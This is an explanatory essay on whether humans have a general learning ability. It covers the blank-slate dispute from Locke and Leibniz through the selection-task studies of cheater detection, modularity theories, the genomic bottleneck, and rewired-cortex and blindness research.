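# Do Humans Have a General Learning Ability? The Blank-Slate Dispute and the Idea of General Intelligence

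## What the blank-slate dispute is about

The blank-slate dispute is a disagreement in philosophy and psychology over where human knowledge and skill come from. On one view, people learn to speak, read, play chess and do physics by applying a general learning ability to what they perceive. On the rival view, people evolved separate learning systems, each suited to its own subject, and the mind only looks like an all-purpose learner from the outside. The dispute matters to the idea of general intelligence because the human mind is the usual example of it.

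*Moderate Empiricism and Machine Learning*, by the philosopher Cameron Buckner (2023), traces the image of the slate to Aristotle, who compared the mind to the wax tablets that Greek students used for notes and cleared by melting the wax. The best-known modern version comes from the English philosopher John Locke, whose *Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1690) asked readers to suppose that the mind begins as "white paper, void of all characters, without any ideas". Locke argued that all our ideas come from experience. The senses supply ideas such as yellow, cold and bitter, and the mind gets ideas such as doubting and reasoning by observing its own operations, which Locke called reflection.

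The German philosopher Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz, in *New Essays on Human Understanding*, replied that experience could not account for all knowledge. The senses present only particular cases, and no number of cases shows that something must be so. The Greeks and Romans always saw day give way to night within twenty-four hours, but near the pole it does not. Mathematics contains truths that hold without exception, so Leibniz concluded that their proof rests on something the mind already has. He thought the mind has this from birth as a disposition rather than as conscious thought, and compared it to a block of marble whose veins trace the figure of Hercules. The sculptor still has to work to bring the figure out, but the block favours that shape over others. Leibniz also suspected that Locke partly agreed with him, because Locke accepted that the mind gets some ideas by reflecting on itself,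 and these do not come through the senses. Bennett's *Leibniz's New Essays* explains that Leibniz had hoped to draw a reply from Locke, but left the book unpublished when Locke died at about the time it was finished.

Early nativists had trouble explaining how knowledge could get into a mind before experience. Plato said the soul remembers an earlier existence, and Descartes said God put the knowledge there. Charles Darwin's theory of natural selection gave later nativists a better explanation, and the argument has since moved from pure philosophy to experiments.

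### Two separate questions

People often treat the dispute as a single choice between nature and nurture. It contains two questions that need separate answers.

One question in the dispute is whether a given piece of knowledge is innate or learned. Scholars have defined "innate" in many ways, and the philosopher Peter Carruthers, in *Innateness in Mind*, adopts the simplest definition, "unlearned." Innate traits can still change; people innately dislike bitter tastes, for example, but can come to enjoy them.

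The other question is whether the learning mechanism is general or specialised. In *Making sense of domain specificity*, the philosophers Margolis and Laurence (2023) define a domain as a subject matter, such as faces, grammar or animals. A domain-specific mechanism deals with one domain or a few closely related ones, while a domain-general mechanism works in the same way across many different ones. They think a mechanism can be tied to its domain by the input it responds to, the way it processes that input or the kind of result it produces, and that any one of these is enough.

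Both questions apply to any mechanism in the mind, and all four combinations of answers are possible.

The desert ant has an innate, specialised mechanism. An ant leaves its nest, a hole in bare sand, and wanders until it finds food, then walks more or less straight home. According to Carruthers, the ant takes its heading from the sun's position at each turn, estimates the distance it has walked from the number of its steps, and keeps updating its estimate of the nest's distance and direction. The ant can use this system only for navigation.

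For a mechanism that is innate and general, Buckner's example is a memory store that can record any experience whatever.

Chess expertise is learned through years of practice and seems specialised, since the skill is directed at a single game. Margolis and Laurence caution that some theorists think the expert's knowledge is specific to chess but the mental mechanisms that use it are general.

Methods of study are learned and general. In *5 myths about learning and innateness*, the psychologist Gary Marcus (2022) mentions spacing out practice and starting a book from its table of contents. Students have to pick up such habits, which help with chemistry as much as with history.

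Proof that an animal or a person learned something does not prove that a general mechanism did the learning, since the ant learns the location of its nest afresh on every trip. Finding a specialised skill in an adult also does not show that the skill evolved, since the chess player's skill is narrow and nobody inherits it.

A mechanism can be called "specialised" because it performs few operations or because it handles few subjects, and empiricists and nativists disagree only about the second kind of limit. The rule of inference called modus ponens illustrates the difference. It lets us conclude "Q" from "if P then Q" and "P". A mechanism that applied only this rule would perform a single operation, but it could do so on premises about physics, literature or any other subject. Margolis and Laurence call such a mechanism functionally specific and domain-general.

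### Why a completely blank mind could not learn

Buckner compares a mind with no innate structure at all to a slab of mineral, which no amount of stimulation would teach anything. Part of the reason is that a person can learn a new way of learning only by using an earlier one. If they also learned the earlier one, they must have used one before that, so they must have started with a way of learning that they did not learn.

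The rest of the reason is that every learner meets a limited number of cases and must generalise beyond them. Suppose the cases are the numbers 2, 4 and 8. A learner who thinks that each number doubles the last will expect 16. But the formula n² − n + 2 also gives 2, 4 and 8 when n is 1, 2 and 3, and its next value is 14. Infinitely many other rules fit the same three numbers and disagree about the fourth. Seeing the fourth would eliminate some of them but leave infinitely many that disagree about the fifth. Something other than the numbers must therefore make the learner prefer doubling. Researchers use the term "inductive bias" for anything that makes a learner prefer one generalisation to another when the data fit both. A learner can acquire new biases from experience, but some earlier bias has to guide that learning too.

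Computer programs that learn also have built-in assumptions. Marcus (2018), in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, cites the computer scientist Pedro Domingos's remark that each family of learning methods has its own. For example, the assumption is continuity for neural networks, and for methods that work from stored examples it is that similar cases belong together. No set of assumptions is best for every problem, which the no-free-lunch theorem states formally. Marcus's main case is AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that in 2017 played the board game Go at a superhuman level without having studied human games. DeepMind described it as starting *tabula rasa*, Latin for a blank slate, but had given it the rules, a procedure for searching through moves and countermoves, and network layers that recognise a pattern of stones wherever it occurs on the board.

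Marcus expresses this as a formula, cognition = f(*a*, *r*, *k*, *e*), where *a* stands for innate algorithms, *r* for innate formats of representation, *k* for innate knowledge and *e* for experience. In a true blank slate, *r* and *k* would be zero and *a* would be close to zero. Marcus attributes roughly this view to Locke. Buckner objects that Locke's blank slate lacks only ideas, and that Locke took for granted a mind able to remember, compare and combine them. The text supports Buckner, because Locke refers in the *Essay* to operations that proceed from the mind's own powers. The behaviourists, the twentieth-century psychologists who tried to explain behaviour through conditioning, also relied on innate mechanisms. The philosopher W. V. Quine, who was sympathetic to them, described the behaviourist as "knowingly and cheerfully up to his neck in innate mechanisms".

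In *Concept Nativism and Neural Plasticity*, Laurence and Margolis (2015) point out that if empiricism meant a mind without innate structure, there would be no empiricists. They argue that the modern dispute is about what kind of innate structures people use to acquire concepts. Empiricists hold that there are few innate concepts, if any, and that people acquire nearly all their concepts through a small number of general-purpose systems. Nativists accept general-purpose systems too, but add a substantial number of innate concepts, many innate systems for learning about particular subjects, or both. For example, an empiricist would say that the same process produces the concepts of number and of agency (things that act with a purpose), and that the two differ because the child's experiences of counting and of people differ. A nativist can say that separate learning systems also contribute.

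Margolis and Laurence (2024), in *Concepts, Core Knowledge, and the Rationalism-Empiricism Debate*, use the term "acquisition base" for all unlearned psychological structures taken together. The term is useful because it makes the disagreement one of degree, about how many specialised systems the base contains and of what kinds. It also makes clear that both sides need evidence, since what the base contains is a question of fact. Some empiricists nonetheless write as if their view should stand until someone proves it wrong.

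### The range of positions

Radical empiricists think the mind starts with almost nothing specialised. Locke and David Hume are the classic figures, and the philosopher Jesse Prinz has revived the view, writing that concepts "are all learned, not innate". One argument for it is that a theory with one way of acquiring knowledge is simpler than a theory with two. The philosopher Mark Cain, in *Innateness and Contemporary Theories of Cognition*, doubts that this counts for much. The rest of the body consists of specialised organs, and spiders spin webs without having learned how, so a mind with no specialised parts would be an odd exception in nature. Learning is also slow, and it can be dangerous when survival depends on what is being learned. Milder empiricists accept a few specialised innate traits, such as a liking for fat and sugar.

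Rational constructivism is the view of Alison Gopnik, Fei Xu and other developmental psychologists who liken children to scientists. Children start with innate theories about, for example, objects and minds, and a general learning process soon overwrites them. The process is Bayesian, meaning that the child gives each hypothesis some probability in advance and raises or lowers it according to how well the hypothesis predicts what happens. A child who suspects that a button lights up a toy presses the button and watches. Gopnik and her colleagues also use this process to answer the poverty of the stimulus, the argument that a learner who knows more than the input could teach must have brought the rest. They argue that evidence that fits many hypotheses can still make one of them the most probable. This answer is sound but incomplete, because the probabilities assigned in advance are themselves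 an inductive bias, and the origin of the first ones still has to be explained. Cain notes that the content of the starting theories is also still open.

On the core knowledge view, innate systems stay in use for life rather than being revised through learning. The psychologist Susan Carey counts three systems, for inanimate objects, agents and number. Elizabeth Spelke counts six: objects, number, places, the forms of plants and artefacts, agents, and social beings. Each system handles its own kind of input and works largely independently of the others. Much of what adults know goes beyond these systems, and Spelke thinks language lets children combine the systems' results. Much of the evidence comes from experiments on what surprises infants. Laurence and Margolis, who are also nativists, think six systems are too few. They list twenty-nine likely candidates, including disease, kinship,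 tools and danger.

Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and others go further and defend massive modularity, the view that the mind consists largely of modules, each dedicated to one kind of task that mattered to human ancestors. In *Nativist Models of the Mind*, Cuffaro defends a version in which the modules also cannot access one another's information. Carey, by contrast, gives a large role to a central system that is not modular. Massive modularity has obvious difficulty explaining human flexibility. People live in the Arctic and in industrial cities, though their ancestors on the African savannah did not evolve modules for either. Modules that can learn would reduce this difficulty, though it is unclear by how much.

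"Nested nativism" is not a standard label. Here it means the view that innate specialised systems do the learning and are arranged in levels, with narrower systems inside broader ones, as in a model proposed by the anthropologist H. Clark Barrett. For instance, a system for learning social rules might contain a narrower one for rules about exchange. A nested nativist can accept that people learn across very wide areas and attribute this to the upper levels. These broad systems could still be specialised by Margolis and Laurence's definition, because the size of a domain makes no difference. A mechanism that learns only about physical objects is as domain-specific as one that learns only about tools, although there are far more objects than tools. An empiricist may fairly reply that a top level broad enough to learn about anything is a general learner.

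### Four meanings of "general"

Writers who call a mind or a machine general may have any of four things in view.

A learning mechanism is general if it works the same way whatever the subject. Associative learning, which links things that occur together, would be general if people used the same process to learn about food, faces and grammar.

General competence is the ability of a person or a machine to perform well in many different fields, whether one mechanism produces that performance or many do.

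In the study of mental tests, general intelligence usually means the g factor, a statistical summary of the positive correlations among people's scores on different tests. Psychologists calculate it from many people's scores, and it describes how those people differ from one another.

In the broadest sense, a general learning ability is the ability to learn anything computable, meaning any pattern that a computer program could produce. The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter turned this idea into a measure called universal intelligence. It averages an agent's performance over all computable environments, giving more weight to simpler ones.

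## Spotting cheats and the case for nested specialised systems

If one general mechanism did all human reasoning, people should reason about equally well on any subject when the logic is the same. In 1966 the psychologist Peter Wason published a puzzle, now called the selection task, that makes this easy to check. Versions of it became the best-known experimental evidence for massive modularity.

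### The card task

Sperber and Girotto (2002), in *Does the selection task detect cheater detection?*, give the standard abstract version of the selection task. Four cards each have a letter on one side and a number on the other, and the visible sides show A, B, 2 and 5. The rule is that a card with an A on one side has a 2 on the other. The participant must choose which cards to turn over to find out whether the rule holds for these four.

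Only an A paired with a number other than 2 would break the rule, so the right cards to turn over are the A, which might have the wrong number behind it, and the 5, which might have an A behind it. Turning over the 2 is pointless, because a B behind it would not break the rule. More than 80% of participants get this wrong, and most of them choose the A and the 2, or the A alone.

People do much better when the rule is about drinking. The participant now plays a police officer in a bar, enforcing the rule that anyone drinking beer must be over 18. The cards show "beer", "Coke", "24 years" and "16 years". More than half of participants correctly check the beer drinker and the sixteen-year-old, although the logic has not changed.

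In the 1980s most researchers attributed the difference to familiarity. Students can remember under-age drinkers, so they easily think of a case that breaks the drinking rule, but nobody has such memories about letters and numbers. The psychologist Leda Cosmides argued instead that the difference arises because the drinking rule is a social contract, meaning that a person who takes a benefit has to meet a requirement, and someone who breaks it is a cheat.

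Cosmides (1989), in *The logic of social exchange*, compared the two explanations by using rules that no participant could have met before. One was that any man who eats cassava root must have a tattooed face. In one story, cassava root was a prized aphrodisiac that only tattooed men were entitled to eat, which made the rule a social contract. In the other, tattooed men merely lived in a different place from other men, so perhaps they ate whatever was available there. Of 24 Harvard undergraduates, 75% solved the social-contract puzzle and 21% solved the non-contract one. For a familiar rule about how people travel to particular cities, the figure was 46%, still well below that for the unfamiliar contract. When Cosmides replaced the tribal law with a private bargain between two people, 71% solved the contract version and 25% the non-contract version.

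Cosmides tested whether deals simply help people to think logically by reversing the rule to "If a man has a tattoo on his face, then he eats cassava root", while keeping a story in which the root was the benefit. The logical choice was now to check the tattooed man and the man who was not eating cassava, but someone looking for cheats would still check the man who was eating it and the man with no tattoo. In two experiments, 67% and 75% of participants chose as someone looking for cheats would, and one person out of 48 made the logical choice.

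Cosmides had predicted this pattern from evolutionary theory. Exchanging favours benefits the giver only if they can stop giving to those who never reciprocate, so exchange cannot evolve in a species whose members are unable to spot cheats. Cosmides and the anthropologist John Tooby concluded that people had evolved, through natural selection, a mechanism dedicated to spotting them. Later studies found the ability in children of three and four, and among the Shiwiar, who hunt and garden in the Ecuadorian Amazon.

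The controls rule out familiarity with the particular rule as an explanation, but not familiarity with exchange in general. Every undergraduate has made thousands of deals and met some cheats, and even a three-year-old has swapped toys. A general learner could have picked up the idea of cheating from such experience and applied it to an unfamiliar rule about cassava. Cosmides acknowledged that the experiments did not test how the procedure develops over a person's life, so they bear more on whether people have a specialised way of reasoning than on whether it is innate.

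### Permission, intention and relevance

The psychologists Patricia Cheng and Keith Holyoak had proposed an alternative in which people learn, from long experience, a scheme for permissions of every kind. Under this scheme, a person who wants to do one thing must first do another. Social contracts would then be just one kind of permission.

Cosmides, Barrett and Tooby (2010), in *Adaptive specializations, social exchange, and the evolution of human intelligence*, tested this with another invented tribal law, which required people to tie a piece of red volcanic rock around the ankle before doing a certain activity. When the activity was going out at night, which students enjoy, 80% solved the puzzle. The figure fell to 52% for staying at home and 44% for taking out the garbage. All three rules are permissions, but only going out is an obvious benefit. The two lower scores are still well above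 the usual scores on abstract rules, which suggests that permission helps a little even where nobody can cheat.

In another experiment, the rule was always that only children living in a certain town could attend its excellent school. Participants had to check the work of volunteers who assigned the places. The researchers varied whether the volunteers meant to break the rule, stood to gain by breaking it, and could easily do so. When all three conditions held, 64% of participants solved the puzzle, compared with 46% when two held and about 26% when one or none did. This is hard to explain if people simply look for violations of permission rules, since an honest mistake also breaks the rule.

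The anthropologist Dan Sperber and the psychologist Vittorio Girotto object to the task itself. In *Relevance Theory explains the Selection Task*, Sperber, Cara and Girotto (1995) argued that people hardly reason about the cards. As they work out what the question means, people form an impression of which cases matter and choose the cards that bear on those cases. If so, making the rule-breaking case easy to picture and worth knowing about should raise the success rate, even when the task doesn't involve cheating.

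Sperber and his colleagues told participants about a fictional prince who boasts that everyone of working age in his principality has a job. Participants had to choose which of four citizens' records to check the claim against, and 70% correctly chose the person of working age and the person without a job. "Unemployed" is an everyday category, and in this story an unemployed person would prove the prince wrong. When the prince claimed instead that everyone over 65 was without a job, only 25% chose correctly.

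In *Inept reasoners or pragmatic virtuosos?*, Girotto, Kemmelmeier and colleagues (2001) used a rule that travellers to East Africa must have a cholera vaccination. When asked to check whether a travel agency's clients had obeyed the rule, 62% of participants chose the right cards. When told that the rule was no longer in force and asked whether misinformed clients had obeyed it anyway, only 15% chose the right cards. Most of the others looked for people who might have followed the rule needlessly.

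Cosmides, Tooby and their colleague Laurence Fiddick replied that when a specialised system and a general one both respond to a problem, the specialised one should take precedence, so cheater detection would override ordinary comprehension. Sperber and Girotto think comprehension comes first, because a person has to understand a puzzle before any reasoning system can process it. Cosmides and colleagues later added that cheating should be most relevant when people manage it despite precautions, yet their participants did worse in that condition. But nobody had measured how relevant the participants found each case, which weakens this argument.

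The unemployment puzzle shows that a high score is not a reliable sign of cheater detection. But it supports empiricism less than empiricists might expect, because Sperber and Girotto regard the comprehension system itself as an evolved module.

Other critics doubt the evolutionary premise. The philosopher Kim Sterelny and the psychologist Michael Tomasello have both argued that early human cooperation largely meant getting food together and sharing it on the spot. Each partner gains by taking part, and a shirker is easy to see, so cheating may not have been a pressing problem. Cosmides and her colleagues answer that exchange occurs in every documented culture and that some forms of it may be two million years old. The dispute depends largely on when people began to repay favours after a delay, since a delay lets a cheat take the benefit and leave. Ancient remains of shared food cannot easily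 show when that began. Bolhuis, Brown and colleagues (2011), in *Darwin in Mind*, add that the card results are compatible with several evolutionary histories, and also with explanations that involve no evolved specialisation.

### The argument for many modules

Even strong evidence for a cheater-detection module would establish only one module. The case for massive modularity rests on more general arguments, and Egeland (2022) sets out two of them in *Evolutionary Psychology and Normal Science*.

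The anthropologist Donald Symons argued that there can be no general problem solver because "there is no such thing as a general problem". Our ancestors had to find food, avoid predators and choose mates, and success meant something different in each case. The premise is true, but the conclusion does not follow. People only ever add particular numbers, yet one procedure handles every sum. Similarly, a few general mechanisms might solve many different problems if the senses supplied them with different information.

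Cosmides and Tooby also argued that a general system would have too many possibilities to consider. A person with ten possible actions at each step has ten billion possible sequences of ten steps, and an animal that tried to evaluate them all would starve before it finished. This is a good argument against unguided search, but a general learner need not search unguided. AlphaGo Zero had far more possible sequences of moves than it could examine, and it learned from its own games which ones were worth considering. A general mechanism might also pass parts of a problem to specialised systems, as Egeland points out.

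The point about success is stronger. AlphaGo Zero could learn because its designers had defined winning, and an animal that learns by trial and error also needs some way to detect its errors. Innate pleasures and pains could provide this for many subjects at once, which is why even most empiricists accept some innate likes and dislikes. Accepting those concedes much less than accepting a separate reasoning system for each subject.

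Cosmides and her colleagues also made the practical argument that computers running general methods at enormous speed had not become intelligent. That was a fair observation in 2010, but neural networks trained by a few general methods have since learned to write software and prove theorems, so the argument is now weak.

### Flexibility and general learning

The range of habitats people live in already counts against massive modularity, and Bolhuis and colleagues strengthen the objection by pointing out that the climate of the Pleistocene, when most human evolution took place, kept changing, as did the way people lived. The stable problems that would shape a module may therefore have been rarer than massive modularity requires.

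A specialised module can still be very abstract, which is part of the answer. Cosmides contrasts people with cleaner fish, which eat the parasites off larger fish. The cleaner only has to recognise its host, and the host only has to recognise the cleaner and not eat it. People exchange tools, food, information and many other things, so a human system for exchange would have to represent costs and benefits whatever was being exchanged. Such a system could handle new goods, such as cassava or tattoos, the first time people exchanged them.

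To explain how people solve problems that fit no single module, Cosmides and Tooby distinguish two kinds of intelligence. Dedicated intelligence is the ability to solve a fixed set of problems, as the desert ant does when it finds its way home. Improvisational intelligence is the ability to work out solutions to new problems. In their view, people can improvise because they have a great deal of dedicated intelligence and ways of combining it. A hunter following tracks, for example, might combine knowledge of animals, places and objects.

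Tooby (2015), in *The Iron Law Of Intelligence*, compares the mind to a team of "idiot savants", each brilliant about one subject and useless elsewhere. Adding members with different talents widens the range of problems the team can handle. Getting them to work together is difficult because their information comes in different formats and needs translating, and because something has to determine which member takes over at any moment. Tooby once felt the lack of a clear rule for this when he was halfway up a cliff in the Sierra, torn between terror of falling and the need to climb on to safety.

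The proposal explains how a collection of narrow systems could be flexible, but much of that flexibility depends on whatever combines them, which has to work across subjects. Some frontal and parietal regions of the brain are candidates for this role. *The hierarchically mechanistic mind* (Badcock, Friston and colleagues, 2019) cites imaging studies in which the same regions were active during many different demanding tasks.

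Animals supply the clearest evidence of general learning. Bolhuis and colleagues think associative learning makes "an unassailable case" for general mechanisms, and their main example is the Rescorla–Wagner rule, usually written ΔV = αβ(λ − V). V is how strongly the animal already expects an outcome, such as food, from all the signals present, and λ is the strongest expectation the outcome can support. α and β set the speed of learning, and ΔV is the change in expectation after one trial. Suppose λ is 1, αβ is 0.5 and a bell always comes before food. The expectation rises from 0 to 0.5, then 0.75, then 0.875, so the animal learns less as the food becomes less surprising. If a light already predicts the food perfectly, λ − V is zero, and the animal learns nothing about a bell added to the light.

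The same rule has explained how honeybees forage, how goldfish learn to avoid something unpleasant and how people judge causes. Egeland adds the g factor to the evidence for general mechanisms. Strict massive modularity, the view that nothing in the mind is general, is therefore hard to defend, and Cosmides and her colleagues accept that people have a few general devices. But the findings on bees and goldfish cannot show that such devices are enough for learning grammar or physics.

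### Barrett's hierarchy

H. Clark Barrett, who worked with Cosmides and Tooby on the 2010 experiments, thinks both sides have the wrong picture of a specialised system. Psychologists tend to assume that such a system must develop the same way in everyone, handle one narrow kind of input and work in isolation, so they count anything flexible as general. In *A Hierarchical Model of the Evolution of Human Brain Specializations*, Barrett (2013) argues that few adaptations anywhere in the body are like that. A trait is an adaptation because natural selection favoured it for what it does, and adaptations can be flexible.

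Evolution usually makes new parts by modifying old ones, which biologists call descent with modification. A crustacean's claws and walking legs are different versions of an ancestral limb, so they share much of their structure and development. Barrett expects brain systems to be related in the same way. Each would share old features with many others and have some newer features of its own, so the systems would form a hierarchy of narrower types within broader ones.

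Barrett's main example is face recognition. It starts with a hypothetical early mammal that has a single system for recognising objects, which becomes better at telling apart whatever the animal looks at often. In some social species, individuals that could distinguish relatives from strangers, or remember who had helped them, had more offspring. Selection could therefore have favoured a mutation that drew attention to eyes, because it would have given the system more practice with faces. Later the system might have split in two, through another mutation or because the brain divides an area that receives two very different kinds of input. One part could then have gradually specialised in faces.

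The result would be a face system inside an object system. It would share some of the object system's traits, such as difficulty with upside-down images, and would still need exposure to faces to develop. Barrett offers this as a hypothetical history, but it shows how a system with an innate plan can depend on learning for its details. The same would be true of language if people have an adaptation for learning it, since one inherited system would produce French in one child and Quechua in another.

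The brain's written-word area fits the scheme in a different way. Writing is too recent for evolution to have built a system for it, so Barrett suggests that reading uses an older system that forms a new specialised area for any class of objects a person sees often. That older system would be innate but very broad, since it could form areas for shapes that no ancestor ever saw.

In Barrett's model the systems also interact, and new abilities can come from new connections between old parts. Language, for instance, lets people talk about what they see and remember. As a network grows, connecting every part to every other takes up too much room, so larger brains, such as the human brain, tend to have more distinct areas. Barrett thinks this division may make a mind more flexible, rather than more rigid as psychologists often assume, because more parts allow more combinations. Programmers build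 software from separate modules for a similar reason.

Barrett's model can also be used to answer Bolhuis and colleagues. If specialised systems descend from common ancestors, they may all have inherited the same way of learning, much as a claw and a leg can have similar joints. Finding the Rescorla–Wagner rule in two areas of life would therefore not prove that a single mechanism serves both.

### What could tell the two views apart

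Barrett's model is harder to test because it can accommodate so much. Its main rival is the view that a general learner becomes specialised through experience. In the developmental version that Badcock and colleagues describe, infants start with a limited set of specialised predispositions, and experience builds the rest of the hierarchy. On both views, we should therefore expect the adult brain to have narrow systems inside broad ones.

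Several familiar kinds of evidence cannot decide between them. The brain's face area becomes more selective as children grow, which could result from practice alone or from an evolved system that needs practice. Adults trained to recognise unfamiliar objects process them somewhat as they process faces, but a face system that evolved from an object system might well respond this way too. Brain damage can impair reasoning about social exchange while sparing reasoning about safety rules, but this doesn't show that either ability is inherited, because brain damage can also destroy the ability to read, which is learned.

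Barrett recommends looking at related species, the problems they face in the wild, and how well a system's design suits its supposed function. Macaques appear to have brain areas for faces that correspond to ours, and many primates depend on recognising one another as individuals, so selection for face recognition is plausible. But macaques also see faces from birth, so the correspondence could have come from similar experience.

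A better test would hold experience constant. If face expertise comes from a general learner, an animal should become just as specialised in any class of objects it sees as early and as often as faces. An evolved face system should still learn faces faster. The fact that human newborns turn towards faces is not enough to show such a system exists, since an innate tendency to look at faces combined with a general learner would also produce an expert in faces. Nativists need to show that the learning itself differs, for example that genes active in one brain region make its tissue respond to experience in a special way. Barrett noted in 2013 that detailed studies of this in the developing human brain would require better technology.

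The useful test for cheater detection would compare children who have had very different amounts of practice at swapping and sharing but similar experience of other rules. If their skill at spotting cheats depends closely on that practice, a general learning ability explains it better. If the skill appears at about the same age regardless of practice, Cosmides and Tooby have a much stronger case than they had from the cassava experiments.

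## Genes, rewired brains and the case for one general learner

If evolution gave people many specialised learning systems, the human genome must hold the instructions for building them as well as the rest of the body. Some empiricists think the genome is too small for this.

### Counting the bits

In *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn* (2019), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador compared how much information the genome can hold with how much it would take to list every connection in the brain.

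The human genome is about 3 billion nucleotides long. Each nucleotide is one of four chemical letters, so it can hold two bits of information. The genome can therefore hold about 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes.

The brain has about 100 billion neurons, each with at least 1,000 synapses, the junctions through which neurons signal to one another. That makes at least 100 trillion connections. Recording one connection means identifying the neuron at the other end out of 100 billion, which takes log₂(10¹¹), or about 37 bits. Recording them all therefore takes about 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits, roughly 600,000 times what the genome can hold. Zador puts the gap at a millionfold, slightly more than these figures give. The true gap may be larger, because this calculation leaves out the strength of each connection and much of the genome has nothing to do with the brain.

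A very small nervous system does not have this problem. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons and about 7,000 synapses. Nine bits can identify one neuron among 302, so listing the target of every synapse takes only about 63,000 bits. Worms of the same inbred strain do have largely the same wiring.

Human genes cannot specify each of the brain's connections, a limit Zador calls the genomic bottleneck. They must instead encode rules by which the brain wires itself as it grows. These rules can be very short. For example, the rule "connect every neuron to its four nearest neighbours" would wire a grid of any size.

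Short rules could still build specialised circuits. Marcus argued in the 2004 book *The Birth of the Mind* that a gene works rather like an if-then line in a computer program: if a cell is in a certain chemical state, it makes a certain protein. Different combinations of the same genes can help to build many structures, and one genome produces both the liver and the eye. The number of genes, or bits, is therefore a poor guide to how many specialised structures they can build.

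Deer mice show that genes can also pass on complicated behaviour. Closely related species dig burrows that differ greatly in length and complexity, and pups raised by foster mothers of another species still dig like their biological parents.

### Opposite conclusions from the same limit

Jacob Cannell used the limit to argue for empiricism in *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* (2015), an essay on the discussion site LessWrong. A universal learning machine, in Cannell's sense, starts with a general learning procedure, a system of rewards and a weak bias towards some ways of processing information. Cannell thinks the human brain is such a machine, born with a rough layout and a few simple circuits, and that people learn everything else, including how to recognise faces and how to reason.

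Cannell gives two evolutionary reasons: copying each extra piece of genetic code takes energy, and evolution is far more likely to find a short set of instructions than a long one. A large brain area also doesn't need to contain much innate design. The human primary visual cortex, where visual signals first reach the cortex, has about 200 million neurons, but simple rules could build it by repeating one pattern.

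Cannell concludes that 99.999% of the adult mind, measured as information, comes from culture. But the amount of information from a source does not measure its influence. An inherited interest in faces might require very little genetic information and still determine what a child spends thousands of hours learning about.

Zador starts from the same limit and concludes that most animal behaviour is innate. A colt walks within hours of birth and a spider can hunt as soon as it hatches, which is too soon for even an excellent learning method to have taught them these skills. Zador thinks natural selection pushes animals to learn only what they need, and to learn it fast. Marcus also thinks the genome has room for specialised systems, and argues that people need a lot of innate structure to learn as they do.

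Zador's examples are less persuasive about people, who spend longer learning than perhaps any other animal. He accepts that the bottleneck favours generic wiring rules, and notes that the visual and auditory cortex have similar circuits. The size of the genome doesn't settle the dispute, because both sides accept that the rules are compact and disagree about what those rules produce. Cannell's more direct evidence comes from brains that developed with unusual input.

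### Ferrets that saw with their auditory cortex

In a series of experiments on newborn ferrets, the neuroscientist Mriganka Sur and colleagues redirected signals from the eyes to the part of the brain that normally handles sound. According to *Cortical GABAergic Interneurons in Cross-Modal Plasticity following Early Blindness*, they removed one of the optic nerve's usual targets and cut the fibres that carry sound signals to the auditory thalamus, a relay station on the way to the auditory cortex. Fibres from the eye then grew into the auditory thalamus. The researchers left the connections from there to the cortex intact, so the auditory cortex developed while receiving visual signals.

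*Against cortical reorganisation* (Makin and Krakauer, 2023) reports that in the adult ferrets, cells in the rewired auditory cortex responded to lines at particular angles. Cells that responded to similar angles were grouped in patches, as they are in visual cortex. The connections within the area also came to resemble those of visual cortex.

A later experiment tested whether the ferrets could use these signals. The researchers rewired one side of the brain and trained the animals to respond one way to light and another to sound. The ferrets could still recognise light through the rewired side after the researchers destroyed the normal visual relay there. When the researchers also destroyed the rewired auditory cortex, the ferrets lost most of this ability but could still detect sound.

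Cannell summed up the ferret work by saying that auditory cortex can become visual cortex just by receiving visual data. When a reader objected that brain areas do the same jobs in nearly everyone, Cannell replied that the ferret work and findings on blind people were "decisive" against evolved modules in the cortex.

Makin and Krakauer think this goes too far. They say a brain area has reorganised only if it receives a new kind of input, performs a computation it could not perform before, and so contributes something new to behaviour. The ferrets' auditory cortex clearly received new input, but the behavioural test only required the ferrets to notice a light, so it did not show that they used the new map of angles. Sur's team had itself suggested that the primary sensory areas all perform similar operations on whatever input they get. Nobody knows whether the experiment would have worked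 if the fibres had gone to the prefrontal cortex, which is involved in planning and control and has a different structure.

This reply weakens Cannell's conclusion but gives empiricism some support. If auditory and visual cortex process their input in the same way, at least one cortical mechanism works across two senses. Barrett's nested model would explain the similarity by common descent. But we can infer little about how a child learns grammar from a ferret's ability to notice a light, so the findings on blind people matter more.

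### The visual cortex of people born blind

In people who have been blind from birth, the visual cortex becomes active when they read Braille or listen to sounds. Some blind people navigate by clicking and listening to the echoes, which also uses areas normally devoted to vision. In one experiment, researchers used magnetic pulses to disrupt activity at the back of the brain while blind people read Braille. The readers made twice as many errors as they did when the pulses were aimed away from the head.

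The visual cortex of blind people is also active during language and arithmetic, which is more surprising. *Functional reorganization of the visual cortex in blindness* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies in which visual areas responded more to meaningful words than to nonsense, and more to sentences with complicated grammar. Blind people with stronger responses did better on tests of grammar. Other visual areas responded more as mathematical problems became harder. In *Evidence from Blindness for a Cognitively Pluripotent Cortex* (2017), the psychologist Marina Bedny argued from such findings that the developing cortex can take on many unrelated functions.

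Makin and Krakauer offer a more modest explanation. Visual areas may receive some touch and sound signals in everyone, and these become stronger when no visual signals compete with them. Researchers can use activity in a sighted person's visual cortex to tell what kind of object the person is hearing. An area may also keep its function while using a different sense. For example, one visual area that responds to pictures of body parts is also active when blind or sighted people feel models of hands. Makin and Krakauer also distrust the Braille experiment, because the effects of magnetic pulses can spread to other areas. The pulses also did more harm over visual cortex than over the cortex that handles touch in the reading hand, which is odd if visual cortex was merely helping with touch.

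They find the same pattern in cats born deaf, which are better than hearing cats at detecting motion and at locating things at the edge of their vision. Researchers cooled small parts of the auditory cortex to switch them off temporarily. Cooling an area that normally locates sounds removed the deaf cats' advantage at locating things by sight, while cooling the primary auditory cortex did not affect their vision. The areas that helped with vision therefore seem to have been doing the same job they would normally do with sound.

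Makin and Krakauer's other argument comes from children born with dense cataracts. Some had them removed as late as age 12, yet could see something straight away and were fooled by a standard visual illusion. This should not have been possible if their visual cortex had been given over to hearing or language. But according to the introduction of *Sound suppresses earliest visual cortical processing after sight recovery*, a study of people who gained their sight late, such people usually keep severe visual impairments, and each week of delay before surgery in childhood lowers the sharpness of their eventual vision. The brain evidently keeps some visual organisation without sight, but needs visual experience to develop it fully.

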